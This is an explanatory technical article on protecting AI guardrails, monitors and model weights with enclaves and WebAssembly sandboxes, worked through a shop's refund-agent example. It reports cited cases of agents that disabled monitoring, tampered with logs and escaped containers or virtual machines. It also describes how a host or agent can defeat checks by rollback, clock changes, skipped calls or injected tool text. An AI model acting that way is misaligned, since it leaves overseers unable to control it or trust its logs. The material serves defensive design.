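# Isolating AI safety logic and model weights with trusted execution environments and WebAssembly sandboxes

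## What enclaves and WebAssembly sandboxes are, and whom each protects

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a region of a computer whose memory and execution the hardware protects from the machine's other software, including the operating system. A WebAssembly sandbox uses software to restrict a program to its own memory and the functions that the surrounding program gives it. Cloud customers use enclaves to process sensitive data on rented machines, and web browsers use WebAssembly to run other people's code at close to full speed. AI engineers use both techniques to separate safety checks and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from software that someone else can read or change.

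Safety checks need isolation because they are normally part of a larger program. In a company's chatbot, for example, the host application is the program that calls the model and acts on the answer. It passes each message through a guardrail before sending it to the model. The guardrail is policy logic, meaning code and rules that decide whether to allow something. It may compare the message with fixed rules or run a small classifier model over it. Whoever controls the host application can read the rules to look for wording that gets past them, change the rules to approve everything, or skip the check by deleting the line that calls it. The host platform is the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) and the firmware under the host application, together with whoever administers them. Control of the platform gives the same powers, because software at that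 level can ordinarily read and write all the memory above it.

The threat can also come from the AI system. An AI agent is a model that runs tools and opens files on a user's behalf, usually under a supervisor program that checks its requests against a policy and keeps a log. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Airlock* that these controls are only as strong as the isolation between supervisor and agent, because an agent that breaks into the supervisor can bypass the policy or alter the log. They cite audits that found some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. So a guardrail may need protection from the people who run the machine, from the program it screens, or from both.

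### How an enclave works

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, gives the usual definition of a TEE in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022). It defines a TEE as an environment that gives some level of assurance that outsiders cannot view data in use there (data confidentiality), alter that data (data integrity) or alter the code (code integrity). Outsiders include other applications, the operating system, the hypervisor, administrators and the owner of the infrastructure. The Consortium requires TEEs to be hardware-based because an attacker who breaks one layer of a computer can get around the security of every layer above it.

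That list does not include secrecy of the code. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the processor needs the first code in readable form to start it. Someone who wants to hide a guardrail's rules would therefore start a small public program inside the enclave and have it fetch the secret part from encrypted storage.

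AMD's SEV-SNP is a good example of this hardware, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes it in detail. An encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data going to the memory chips and decrypts data coming back, using a separate key for each virtual machine. A separate security processor on the same chip generates the key and never gives it to other software. Data inside the chip is unencrypted. A hypervisor that reads the virtual machine's memory gets only ciphertext, and on current chips the operator can block access to the ciphertext too.

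Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering, because the hypervisor decides which physical page of memory backs each address the virtual machine uses. Without decrypting anything, it could restore an old copy of a page, and a guardrail might keep using last month's list of blocked requests. AMD's processors therefore keep a table of which virtual machine owns each physical page and at what address the page belongs. The processor checks the table whenever the virtual machine uses its private memory or the hypervisor tries to write there, and it raises a fault if the entry doesn't match. So the virtual machine either reads the value it last wrote or gets an error.

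The security processor also has a signing key, which it derives from fuses set during manufacture. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into the machine. It later signs a report of that measurement with the key. A remote party can check the signature against AMD's certificates to learn which code the machine loaded, a procedure called remote attestation. Attestation does not show whether the code is sound, and Asad and colleagues stress that a backdoored program gets just as genuine a signature as a sound one.

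These protections shift trust more than they remove it. The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold, so a bug anywhere in it can defeat that protection. On an ordinary cloud server, the TCB includes the hardware, the provider's operating system and hypervisor, and the customer's own software. An enclave removes the provider's operating system and hypervisor from the TCB. ANSSI divides what remains into a manufacturer's share (the processor, its memory controller, the encryption engine and their firmware) and a user's share (the code inside the enclave). It adds that the division is rarely so clean in practice, since cloud providers often put their own start-up firmware into the user's share.

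Enclaves are not designed to stop every attack. The host platform decides when an enclave runs and can stop it at any time. Side channels, which leak information through timing or other physical effects of a computation, remain a risk. ANSSI writes that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets, and Asad and colleagues likewise put tampering with a running machine outside what SEV-SNP guarantees. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to AI security, repeats a vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", but that claim looks wrong. ANSSI also judges enclaves not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, though it still recommends them as an added layer of defence.

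### Kinds of enclave

Enclave products differ mainly in how much they enclose. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian et al., 2025) distinguishes enclaves for a single process from enclaves for a whole virtual machine. The best-known process enclave is Intel SGX, released in 2015. A developer splits a program in two and puts only the sensitive part into protected memory. This keeps the TCB small and leaves the operating system out of it, but splitting the program takes work, and a mistake can leak secrets into the unprotected part. The first version of SGX also had only about 128 MB of protected memory for all the enclaves on a machine, which was plenty for a set of rules but far too little for a large language model. Intel later made the memory more flexible and dropped SGX from its personal-computer chips, but kept it on Xeon server chips.

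A confidential VM is an enclave the size of a whole virtual machine. Existing software runs in it without changes, but the TCB includes the guest operating system, the one inside the virtual machine. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA all provide confidential VMs. Intel relies on one highly privileged software module to keep the hypervisor out, while AMD relies on hardware checks and the security processor. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) treats this contrast as central, though AMD's security processor also runs firmware that can have bugs, which makes the contrast less sharp. Arm uses a thin layer of trusted firmware, the Realm Management Monitor. According to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), no production cloud offered Arm CCA in early 2026, and Abdollahi and colleagues had to estimate the speed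 of their Arm-based design on a development board.

It is unclear how far confidential VMs have displaced process enclaves. In October 2025, ANSSI still considered process enclaves more popular commercially, but two months later Michaud and colleagues wrote that confidential VMs had taken over the cloud. Both attribute the appeal of confidential VMs to convenience.

AWS Nitro Enclaves instead rely on Amazon's hypervisor, which splits a second virtual machine off from the one a customer rents. The second machine has no storage, no outside network and no way to log in, only a socket to the customer's main machine. This keeps out the customer's own administrators and any intruder on the main machine, but it can hardly keep out Amazon, which runs the hypervisor. Michaud and colleagues could not establish how much Amazon's dedicated hardware contributes, and they count the product as a TEE partly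 because others in the field do.

Arm TrustZone, which dates from 2004 and is common in phones, splits a device into a normal world and a single secure world with its own operating system. Parties who distrust one another would have to share that secure world, so TrustZone suits a phone maker better than a cloud provider. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) lists TrustZone as lacking memory encryption but having remote attestation, while ANSSI leaves it out of its analysis because it finds no remote attestation of the code. They may disagree about whether to count the software that other companies supply on top, since TrustZone itself is only hardware isolation.

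Graphics processors (GPUs), on which most large models run, now have a protected mode as well. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) runs an agent's control logic in an Intel TDX virtual machine and the model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Anyone who checks the result has to trust both Intel and NVIDIA.

| Enclave type | What it encloses | What its user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one process | Intel's processor and microcode; the enclave's own code |
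| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Intel's processor and TDX module; the guest operating system and everything else inside |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | AMD's processor, security processor and firmware; the guest operating system and everything else inside |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine | The processor, its monitor firmware and the Realm Management Monitor; the guest operating system and everything else inside |
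| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from a customer's own | Amazon's hypervisor and hardware; the software in the enclave |
| Arm TrustZone | One secure world per device | The chip and its firmware; the secure operating system |
| GPU confidential computing (NVIDIA H100) | Model computation on the GPU | NVIDIA's hardware and firmware; the confidential VM that drives the GPU, and that VM's manufacturer |

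### What a WebAssembly sandbox does

WebAssembly (Wasm) is a format for compiled programs, which are called modules. A runtime, such as Wasmtime, loads, compiles and confines the module. Each module has its own block of memory, separate from its code, and the runtime stops any read or write outside that block. According to *Exploring the Use of WebAssembly in HPC* (2023), a module cannot perform any input or output by default. It can reach the outside world only through host functions, which are functions outside the sandbox that the host application lets it call. If the only host function reads the clock, the module can tell the time but cannot open files or send messages. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI), a standard set of host functions, also requires an explicit grant for each resource. This design suits a rule-based guardrail, which needs little more than a request to examine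 and a way to return a verdict.

### Who is safe from whom

A Wasm sandbox protects the host from the module, but it doesn't protect the module from the host. *SoK* (2024), a survey of techniques for analysing WebAssembly, describes how the host environment creates the buffer that holds the module's memory. The host can therefore read and write that memory. A company that ships its policy logic as a Wasm module to a customer's server can assure the customer that a bug in the policy will not corrupt the server, but it cannot stop the customer from reading the policy or changing its output from "deny" to "allow".

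An enclave protects in the opposite direction. The host platform cannot read or silently change the enclave's contents, but the enclave does not by itself confine them. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) note in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* that a standard confidential VM hides its workload from the host but assumes that everything inside the VM is mutually trusted. Asad and colleagues similarly point out that an attacker who can send malicious input to a flawed guest kernel can exploit it just as on any other Linux machine. If an operator puts an agent and its supervisor in one confidential VM, the cloud provider's staff can no longer tamper with the supervisor, but the agent still can if it takes over their shared operating system. Abdollahi and colleagues avoid this by giving the supervisor its own confidential VM.

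Another option is to nest one technique in the other. *Twine* (2021) and its extension, *A Comprehensive Trusted Runtime for WebAssembly with Intel SGX* (2023), place an entire Wasm runtime inside an SGX enclave and let modules reach the operating system only through WASI. They call this a two-way sandbox because the enclave shields its contents from the host platform while the sandbox confines the module. The runtime can still read and alter the module, but the enclave's measurement now includes the runtime, so the module's owner can check which runtime it is before handing anything over. This seems a real gain, since the owner has to worry about one known program instead of a whole machine.

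Thijsman and colleagues apply the idea to several parties who distrust one another, giving each a separate Wasm component in one SEV-SNP virtual machine. In their benchmarks, the combination added almost nothing to the running time of programs that access memory in order, but roughly doubled it for programs that access memory out of order. The hardware protection added little to the running time of programs already running in Wasm.

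### What a safety check needs besides isolation

Isolation is only part of what makes a check dependable. The classic statement of the rest is by Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. Anderson and his panel worried about a user who would simply modify an operating system to bypass its security controls, which is close to the chatbot problem above. Their remedy was the reference monitor, a component that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program may do. They set three requirements for any implementation:

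- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson's example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of the HIS 635 mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran in a mode that suspended the memory check, which broke the second requirement. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would break the third requirement, because the system and its supporting software ran to 200,000–300,000 instructions. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since testers had already broken into it several times.

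An enclave is most useful against tampering. It cannot make the host application call the guardrail, and whoever controls that application can remove the call. The designer therefore has to ensure that every request must pass through the guardrail. Abdollahi and colleagues do this by giving the agent's virtual machine no usable network or storage device of its own, so that every outside request goes through the supervisor. If the host platform shuts the enclave down, the check is safe only if nothing can proceed without its answer.

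The size requirement is harder to meet. A Wasm module that holds a few hundred rules may be small enough to examine, but the TCB also includes its runtime and, if the module runs in a confidential VM, the guest operating system. An ordinary Linux kernel is many times the size of the system that Anderson rejected. Guardrails that use a classifier add another difficulty because nobody knows how to test a neural network completely. Duddu and colleagues argue that running a model inside a TEE is not enough, and they add what they call an attested reference monitor, which checks each of an agent's actions against a list fixed in advance. For tool calls and system calls, this is close to what Anderson had in mind. However, the monitor uses a language model to decide whether an action complies with a regulation, and that part cannot meet the third requirement.

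## Deciding what to protect and from whom

The choice between a Wasm sandbox, a separate machine and an enclave depends on what needs protection (the assets) and on who might attack it (the adversaries), so a designer starts by listing both.

This invented example illustrates the lists, and later sections return to it. A shop runs a support agent that can refund customers without staff approval, up to 200 dollars an order and ten orders an hour. A small rule module checks both limits. An 8-billion-parameter fraud classifier scores how suspicious each request looks, and the shop refuses requests that score above a threshold. A payment credential, a secret key that the shop's payment company recognises, then authorises the transfer. The payment company accepts only one refund per order. The shop rents the language model that drives the agent, so protecting that model's weights is the provider's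 job.

### What each asset needs

An asset needs secrecy if an attacker gains something by reading it, and integrity if an attacker gains something by changing it.

| Asset | Secrecy | Integrity | What happens without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule code, including the 200-dollar limit | No | Yes | Someone changes 200 to 2,000 |
| Count of refunds in the past hour | No | Yes, and freshness | Someone restores an old count and gets ten more refunds |
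| Classifier weights | Yes | Yes | A fraudster with a copy tries out requests in private until one passes |
| Classifier threshold | Preferably | Yes | Someone raises it until the classifier blocks nothing |
| Payment credential | Yes | Hardly, since an altered key just fails | Someone with a copy pays out refunds with no check at all |
| Refund log | Yes, because it names customers | Yes | A thief deletes the entries that show the theft |
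| Weights of the rented language model | Yes, unless public | Yes | A rival copies the model, or an intruder alters its behaviour |

The 200-dollar rule needs integrity but not confidentiality, because a customer who learns the limit can do nothing with it except ask for 200 dollars. Integrity has to cover the rule module's version as well as its content. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes attackers who reinstall an outdated enclave program, perhaps one with known flaws, to get at the data that version could decrypt. Similarly, if last year's rule module allowed 500 dollars, a host could get around the current limit by running the old module unmodified.

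Other rules do need to stay secret. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that even a partial leak of an agent's prompts and decision logic makes the agent much easier to attack by prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. A guardrail's list of suspicious phrases needs to stay secret for the same reason.

They also argue that weights need protection from tampering even when they are public, since removing a single critical parameter can ruin a model's output. They add the key-value cache to the list of assets, which stores a language model's intermediate results for text it has already processed. Someone who reads the cache may be able to reconstruct that text, and someone who changes it may be able to steer the model without changing the visible prompt. If the shop's classifier is a language model, its cache holds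 data from customers' messages, which encrypting the weights file would not protect.

The credential is probably the most important asset in the table. Anyone with a copy can call the payment company directly, bypassing the rules, the count and the classifier. If only the guardrail has the credential, the host application cannot get a refund by skipping the check. In Airlock, Abdollahi and colleagues have the supervisor keep the credentials and use them only for requests that the policy allows, so an agent that found another way onto the network would still not have them. The guardrail must also write the payment instruction itself. Otherwise a compromised host application could get a refund of 150 dollars approved and then send the payment company an instruction for 190 dollars on a different order.

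### Why the hourly limit is harder than the 200-dollar limit

The rule module can check the 200-dollar limit from a single request. To check the hourly limit, it also needs the current time and the number of orders the agent has already refunded. An attacker who controls the host can falsify both.

*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a nearly identical case, in which a program in an enclave allows ten guesses at a password. The program reads a counter from disk and adds one. If the result is above ten, it refuses. Otherwise it writes the new value to disk and checks the guess. An attacker can keep an old copy of the disk, use up the guesses, crash the enclave, put the old copy back and start again. Confidential VMs stop the host from restoring old memory, but they do not protect the disk.

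Encryption doesn't help, because the attacker can restore the old disk without reading it. Checksums on the disk don't help either, because the old checksums match the old data. A running enclave can keep a checksum in its own memory and detect the change, but a crash wipes that memory, and the restarted program cannot distinguish the attack from an ordinary power cut. In the shop's case, the attacker could gain up to 2,000 dollars each time. A host might also start two copies of the enclave, each with its own count, and double the limit.

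Chu and colleagues distinguish rollback detection, where the program notices stale data and stops, from rollback resistance, where it also recovers the latest data and continues. Detection is enough for the shop, because staff can handle refunds while the agent is down. The usual tool is a monotonic counter, a hardware counter that can only go up. The enclave saves the counter's value with its data, then checks the saved value against the counter when it restarts. According to *CRISP* (2024), the counters in Intel SGX and in Trusted Platform Modules (security chips found on many motherboards) were too slow and too short-lived to be practical. Speed hardly matters at ten refunds an hour, but lifespan might, because that rate allows up to 87,600 refunds a year.

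The host can also defeat the limit by changing the clock. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* lists a false time among the inputs that a misbehaving host can feed to a confidential VM. A host that moves the clock forward by an hour gets ten new refunds without touching the disk, so even perfect rollback protection would not enforce the limit. The guardrail might avoid both problems by requesting the current time and a list of the past hour's refunds from the payment company over an authenticated connection. The host cannot alter the company's records, but it can block the reply, in which case the guardrail should refuse the refund.

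### The adversaries, from weakest to strongest

The weakest adversary is a plug-in, a piece of code that the host application loads to do one job. The shop might use one to read the receipts that customers attach. The plug-in may have a bug that a specially made receipt can exploit, or its author may be malicious. A Wasm sandbox is enough to keep it out of the rest of the program's memory, but does nothing about the text it returns. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes tool servers that get agents to leak data by hiding instructions in tool descriptions. A sandboxed receipt reader could similarly hide instructions in the text it returns.

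A compromised agent follows an attacker's instructions or pursues its own aims, and may be able to run any code in its environment. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in an ordinary virtual machine and routes all its file and network traffic through a monitor outside. Its guarantee holds even if the agent is wholly hostile, but assumes that the host is trustworthy and that the agent cannot escape from the virtual machine. Abdollahi and colleagues doubt the second assumption, citing agents that have escaped from both containers and virtual machines. An escaped agent may gain an administrator's powers. This risk is more serious for an agent that writes and runs code than for one that can only fill in a refund request.

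If an attacker has taken over the host application, a guardrail in a Wasm module inside that application is as exposed as the rest of the program. Running the guardrail in a separate process under its own user account can protect it, since the operating system keeps the application out. A separate virtual machine can also protect it. The credential must be kept in the guardrail's process or virtual machine.

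A root administrator or cloud operator controls the operating system that enforces those boundaries. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) assumes such an adversary, who controls the hypervisor, device drivers, network, storage and scheduler. ANSSI has reservations about enclaves but considers them the only commercially available hardware protection against this attacker. It considers ordinary virtual machines adequate against other customers on the same machine.

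The administrator may also collude with the agent. A single enclave around the guardrail still protects the rules and the credential if the agent runs outside it, but the administrator could give the agent a second network connection that bypasses the guardrail. In Airlock, the agent also has its own enclave, and trusted firmware prevents the host from connecting the agent to anything except the supervisor. This adds little protection for refunds, because the agent can't issue them over a second connection without the credential. It matters much more if the shop wants to keep customers' addresses private, because every connection has to pass through the guardrail and the host must not be able to read the agent's memory.

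Someone with physical access can tamper with the memory chips and the wiring between them and the processor. The Confidential Computing Consortium says enclaves should address simple physical attacks, such as monitoring the memory bus, but according to ANSSI, vendors promise no protection against them, so a designer should assume none. The strongest adversary is the chip maker, or anyone who can obtain or demand its keys, because every attestation depends on those keys.

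| Adversary | Weakest boundary that answers it | What the boundary leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy or injected plug-in | Wasm sandbox | Misleading output |
| Compromised agent | Separate process or virtual machine | Escape through a bug in the operating system or hypervisor |
| Compromised host application | Separate process or virtual machine that also holds the credential | False information about the customer's request |
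| Root administrator or cloud operator | One enclave, with attestation and rollback protection | Shutdown, side channels, targeted attacks |
| Administrator working with the agent | Two enclaves, so far a research prototype | Shutdown, some covert channels |
| Someone with physical access | Nothing now sold; use guarded premises | – |
| Chip maker | Nothing now sold | – |

This section orders adversaries by how much of the machine each one controls, but other orders are possible. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) ranks a compromised agent above a malicious cloud operator. That ranking makes more sense for groups of agents that act on one another's messages, because an enclave can help prove which program sent a message but cannot show that the message is honest.

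None of these boundaries corrects a bad policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a software reference monitor against compromised agents and explicitly assumes that the policy matches what the user wants. An injected agent in the shop can still request ten refunds of 200 dollars every hour. If the classifier doesn't catch them, the shop loses 2,000 dollars an hour even though every boundary is intact.

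### What it costs to choose too strong a boundary

An enclave changes which code the shop has to trust, not always for the better. AgenTEE (Abdollahi et al.) estimates that Arm CCA removes a hypervisor of about 300,000 lines from the TCB and relies instead on about 27,000 lines of firmware. That is worthwhile for someone who distrusts the host, but a shop that owns its server and trusts its administrators gains much less. Moving the guardrail from a process into a confidential VM also adds a second operating system and the code that handles attestation.

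The second operating system also needs extra hardening. ANSSI explains that a kernel written for ordinary machines trusts its hardware, but the host supplies a confidential VM's virtual devices and can send malicious data through any of them.

Enclaves also make a service harder to run. A key service has to check the attestation before releasing the credential. If the cloud provider runs the key service, the operator is trusting the provider again. If an independent company runs it, ANSSI warns that a failure at either company or in the link between them can stop the whole system. Forough and colleagues also list memory limits and slower communication with devices as new weaknesses.

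An organization that skips this work gets much less from confidential computing. *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (Confidential Computing Consortium, 2026) describes the technology as a set of capabilities whose benefits grow with how deeply a customer integrates them. A customer who switches on a confidential VM but never checks its attestation makes it harder for an administrator to read the memory directly, but has no proof of which code is running.

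Code in an enclave is harder to debug because the enclave shuts out the shop's own engineers. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* confirms that, for that product, even the root user of the main machine is shut out. If the rule module wrongly refuses a refund, nobody can log in to find out why. Nitro Enclaves have a debug mode. *AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a manual page for QEMU, software that launches them, says this mode exposes the enclave's console output to the machine outside. Engineers can use it to reproduce a fault with test data, but they should never give the real payment credential to an enclave in that mode.

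For a shop with its own server and trusted administrators, the table therefore suggests a fairly modest design. The receipt reader runs in a Wasm sandbox, and a separate process holds the rules, the classifier and the credential. The count can be kept in an ordinary file that only this process may write to, because the shop trusts the system that protects the file. If the shop rents its server and wants protection from the provider's staff, the guardrail has to move into an enclave and the count needs rollback protection. A confidential VM is the more natural choice of enclave because the classifier's weights take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, over a hundred times the protected memory of the first SGX chips.

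## Running policy logic as a WebAssembly module

In the shop's design, one process holds both the refund rules and the payment credential, so a bug in the rules could expose the credential. Compiling the rules to a Wasm module removes most of that risk. It also lets the shop replace the rules without rebuilding the surrounding program, or buy rules from a fraud-prevention company without giving that company's code unrestricted access to the process. The guardrail process becomes the module's host application.

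### How the sandbox confines a module

A Wasm file is largely a list of typed functions, and the runtime validates all of them before the module runs. It checks that every instruction receives values of the right type and that every call names a function that exists. Wasm has no instruction for jumping to an arbitrary address, so a branch can only go to the start or end of an enclosing block of code. A module can still choose which function to call while it runs, but the runtime checks that function's type and stops the module if it doesn't match the type the call expects, according to *Security*, a page by WebAssembly's developers. An attacker therefore can't make the module execute its own data or enter a function halfway through.

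The module keeps its data in linear memory, a single array of bytes. A pointer in the original program becomes an offset into this array, and the runtime must ensure that every offset falls inside it. It can compare each offset with the array's length, which slows every access slightly. Wasmtime's *Security* describes a faster default that leaves the check to the processor. The runtime reserves enough addresses for every offset a 32-bit module can express, but attaches real memory only to the part in use. Any access beyond that part causes a page fault, which the runtime turns into a trap, an immediate stop that returns control to the host application with an error. Wasmtime also leaves 2 gigabytes of empty addresses in front of the array, in case a compiler bug treats a large offset as a negative number.

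Ordinary compiled programs store the return address of each function call among their data, where an overflowing buffer can overwrite it and divert the program. A Wasm runtime stores return addresses outside linear memory, where no instruction in the module can reach them. But an overflow can still damage the module's other data, as the WebAssembly project acknowledges. If the shop wrote its rules in C with such a bug, a carefully crafted request might change the limit from 200 to 2,000 dollars without touching anything outside the sandbox.

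A module lists the host functions it imports by name and type. The host application decides which ones to supply, and a module with a missing import won't start. With WASI, a module can open only files in directories that the host application has given it access to. A refund rule needs no files, network or clock, so the shop can reject any version that imports functions for using them. Thijsman and colleagues automate this check with a system that quarantines each submitted component, compares its WASI imports with a list that all parties agreed on beforehand, and discards the component if the two differ.

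None of this stops an endless loop. Wasmtime offers two remedies:

- **Fuel** is a budget of work. The runtime deducts from it as the module executes instructions and raises a trap when nothing is left.
- **Epochs** are ticks of a counter that the host application advances at regular intervals. The compiled module checks at each function entry and each turn of a loop whether the counter has passed a deadline.

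Epoch checks add less overhead than fuel metering, but they depend on real time, so a busy machine might cut off a request that would normally pass. Fuel metering stops the same computation at the same point on every run. Neither can interrupt a host function that the module is waiting for, so any host function that uses the network needs its own timeout. *Security model*, the documentation of a small Wasm runtime for Erlang programs, also lists a limit on the number of host calls. The host application can cap memory as well.

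Wasmtime's *What is considered a security vulnerability?* classes a module's ability to loop forever without yielding in asynchronous fuel mode as a vulnerability, but does not extend this to a module that takes forever to compile. The shop should therefore compile new rules before putting them into service, so that a slow compile doesn't keep a customer waiting. A bug in the runtime or a processor flaw such as Spectre may still let a module read memory outside the sandbox.

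### Compiling a policy from Rego

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source program that evaluates policies written in a language called Rego. It can also compile them to Wasm. OPA's *What is WebAssembly (Wasm)?* describes the resulting module as a planned evaluation of one policy and one query, not a copy of the OPA server. People rarely write policies in Wasm directly because the format offers only integers and floating-point numbers, as the OPA project noted when it introduced the compiler.

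This Rego policy expresses both of the shop's limits:

```
package refund

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.amount_cents > 0
    input.amount_cents <= 20000
    data.refunds_last_hour >= 0
    data.refunds_last_hour < 10
}
```

`input` is the request, and `data` holds background facts, in this case the number of refunds in the past hour. All four conditions must hold for `allow` to be true, and the `default` line makes it false otherwise. The lower bounds are needed because Rego compares values of different types and ranks null below every number. Without the first condition, a request with a null amount would satisfy the 200-dollar limit.

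The command `opa build -t wasm -e refund/allow refund.rego` compiles the policy. The `-e` option names the entry point, the rule whose value the module will report. To get a decision, the host application then goes through these steps:

1. It loads the module and supplies a block of memory and seven host functions.
2. It calls the module's `opa_malloc` function to reserve space, copies the request there as JSON text, and calls `opa_json_parse` to turn the text into a value.
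3. It does the same for the background data.
4. It creates an evaluation context, attaches the input and the data to it, and calls `eval`.
5. It fetches the result, has the module convert it to JSON text, and reads that text from the shared memory.

Newer modules also have an `opa_eval` function that does most of this work in one call. For a permitted refund, the output text is `[{"result": true}]`.

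The parsed data can stay in the module's memory between requests. This saves time for a long list that rarely changes, but a program that loaded the count at start-up and never updated it would keep checking the hourly limit against an old number. The guardrail should also handle one request at a time. Otherwise it could check two simultaneous requests against the same count of nine and let both through.

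The compiler puts only some of Rego's many built-in functions into the module. It leaves out `http.send`, for example, which makes a web request. If a policy uses that function, the module calls one of five generic host functions and passes a number that identifies the built-in. The host application must then run the built-in and return the result. SUSE's *Builtin support* lists as a limitation that Kubewarden, a program that applies policies to Kubernetes clusters, did not yet provide certain built-ins.

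These generic functions weaken the check on imports because every OPA module imports the same seven, whether or not its policy uses the network. The module also exports a list of the built-ins it needs, and the shop can reject a policy that lists `http.send`. But a malicious module could leave a built-in off the list and call it anyway, so the host application should refuse calls to any built-in it hasn't approved. The refund policy doesn't need any of these built-ins, because the guardrail process can fetch the count from the payment company and pass it in as data, without giving the module network access.

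### Treating every failure as a refusal

The refund module can give a clear answer, give no answer, or stop partway.

| What happens | What the host application gets |
|---|---|
| Request for 150 dollars, three refunds so far | `[{"result": true}]` |
| Request for 250 dollars | `[{"result": false}]` |
| Request with no amount | `[{"result": false}]`, because of the `default` line |
| Request with no amount, and a policy without the `default` line | `[]`, an empty list |
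| The module reads outside its memory | A trap |
| OPA's compiled code meets an internal error | A call to the host function `opa_abort` |
| The module runs out of fuel or passes its epoch deadline | A trap |

Only the first row should lead to a payment, because an attacker can often cause a failure on purpose. If the shop paid refunds whenever the check crashed, any customer who found a request that crashes it, perhaps one long enough to use up the fuel, could get any amount. Mistaken refusals do the shop much less harm, since its staff can handle those requests by hand. Refusing when the check fails does let attackers delay refunds, so a system that controls something urgent might need a human on call.

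The safe way to write the call is to refuse by default and approve only if `result` is exactly the Boolean value true. In JavaScript, every list counts as true in a condition, even an empty list or one that contains a refusal, so a program that tested the whole list instead of the value inside it would approve every request that didn't crash the module.

The host application also provides `opa_abort`, which must end the evaluation, for example by throwing an exception. If it returned instead, the module might continue running after an internal error. After a trap, the module's memory may contain incomplete changes, so the host should discard that instance and start a new one.

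Careful error handling doesn't help if the policy itself turns a missing field into an approval. Suppose the policy defined `deny` as true when the amount exceeds 20,000 cents, and `allow` as true when `deny` is not. A request with no amount makes the comparison undefined, so `deny` is not true and the module returns a well-formed approval. A policy that lists the conditions for approval avoids this problem.

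### Proxies and agent tools

Proxy-Wasm is a specification for modules that run inside a network proxy, a program such as Envoy that relays requests between other programs. The proxy calls the module when a request's headers arrive and again as pieces of the body arrive. The module can let the request continue, hold it, or answer it with an error. A module that enforces a refund limit would have to hold the request until the whole body arrives, because an attacker could otherwise put the amount in the last piece. If a module crashes, Envoy by default returns an error to the caller. An operator can configure Envoy to skip the module instead, which may be reasonable for one that collects statistics but would be a serious mistake for the refund module.

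Agent developers also use Wasm to confine code written by a model. Willison (2026), in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, compiled a small Python interpreter to Wasm so that an agent's code could run under Wasmtime with limited memory, a fuel budget and a few host functions. He set the budget to 20 million units but wasn't confident in it because he found the units hard to reason about. He also challenged GPT-5.5 to break out of the sandbox, and it had not managed to. Even so, he recommends the package only to people willing to take a significant risk.

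NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* suggests running such code in the user's browser. The server sends the model's Python code there, and a Wasm build of Python runs it, so malicious code can't reach the server or other users. This works well for drawing a chart, but it would not work for the refund check because the customer controls the browser.

Nobody can guarantee that a Wasm sandbox will contain a malicious program, because runtimes have bugs. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), which proposes Wasm for financial agents, overstates the protection when it says that such a program remains "permanently trapped" in the sandbox. More importantly for finance, a program can do harm without escaping. If the host application gives it a function that makes payments, it can make bad payments through that function.

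### What a signature adds

A signature lets the shop check where a module came from. The policy's author signs a hash of the file with a private key, and the host application checks the signature with the matching public key before loading the file. This check detects a module that someone altered on the download server or in transit, but last year's version with the 500-dollar limit would still pass because its signature is also valid. To block outdated versions, the author has to include a version number in the signed data, and the host application has to store the lowest version it accepts.

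A signature on the Wasm file also doesn't cover the machine code that the runtime compiles from it. An operator who stores the compiled code to speed up startup must protect that copy separately, because Wasmtime can't validate compiled code the way it validates a Wasm file. Anyone who can replace the compiled copy can run arbitrary code in the guardrail process, with access to its credential.

Knowing who wrote a module matters because a sandbox does not make the module's verdict correct. *TrustMee* (2026) packages the code that checks attestations from different kinds of hardware as Wasm components, so a verifier can run it without trusting it with the rest of the system. A malicious component could still approve a forged attestation from inside its sandbox. Anyone relying on the verdict therefore needs another reason to trust the component, such as a signature from a known author.

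These protections work only if the host application is uncompromised, because it checks the module's signature. If the shop had loaded the rule module inside the program that drives the agent, an intruder who took over that program could skip the signature check and load a module that approves everything. The intruder could also keep the genuine module and give it false inputs, such as describing a 2,000-dollar refund as 150 dollars or reporting that no refunds had gone out that hour. Even with accurate inputs, the intruder could ignore a refusal and pay the refund anyway. The separate guardrail process prevents an intruder in the agent's program from doing any of this, but anyone who controls the guardrail process still can. On a rented server, that includes the provider's administrators.

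### Running the runtime inside an enclave

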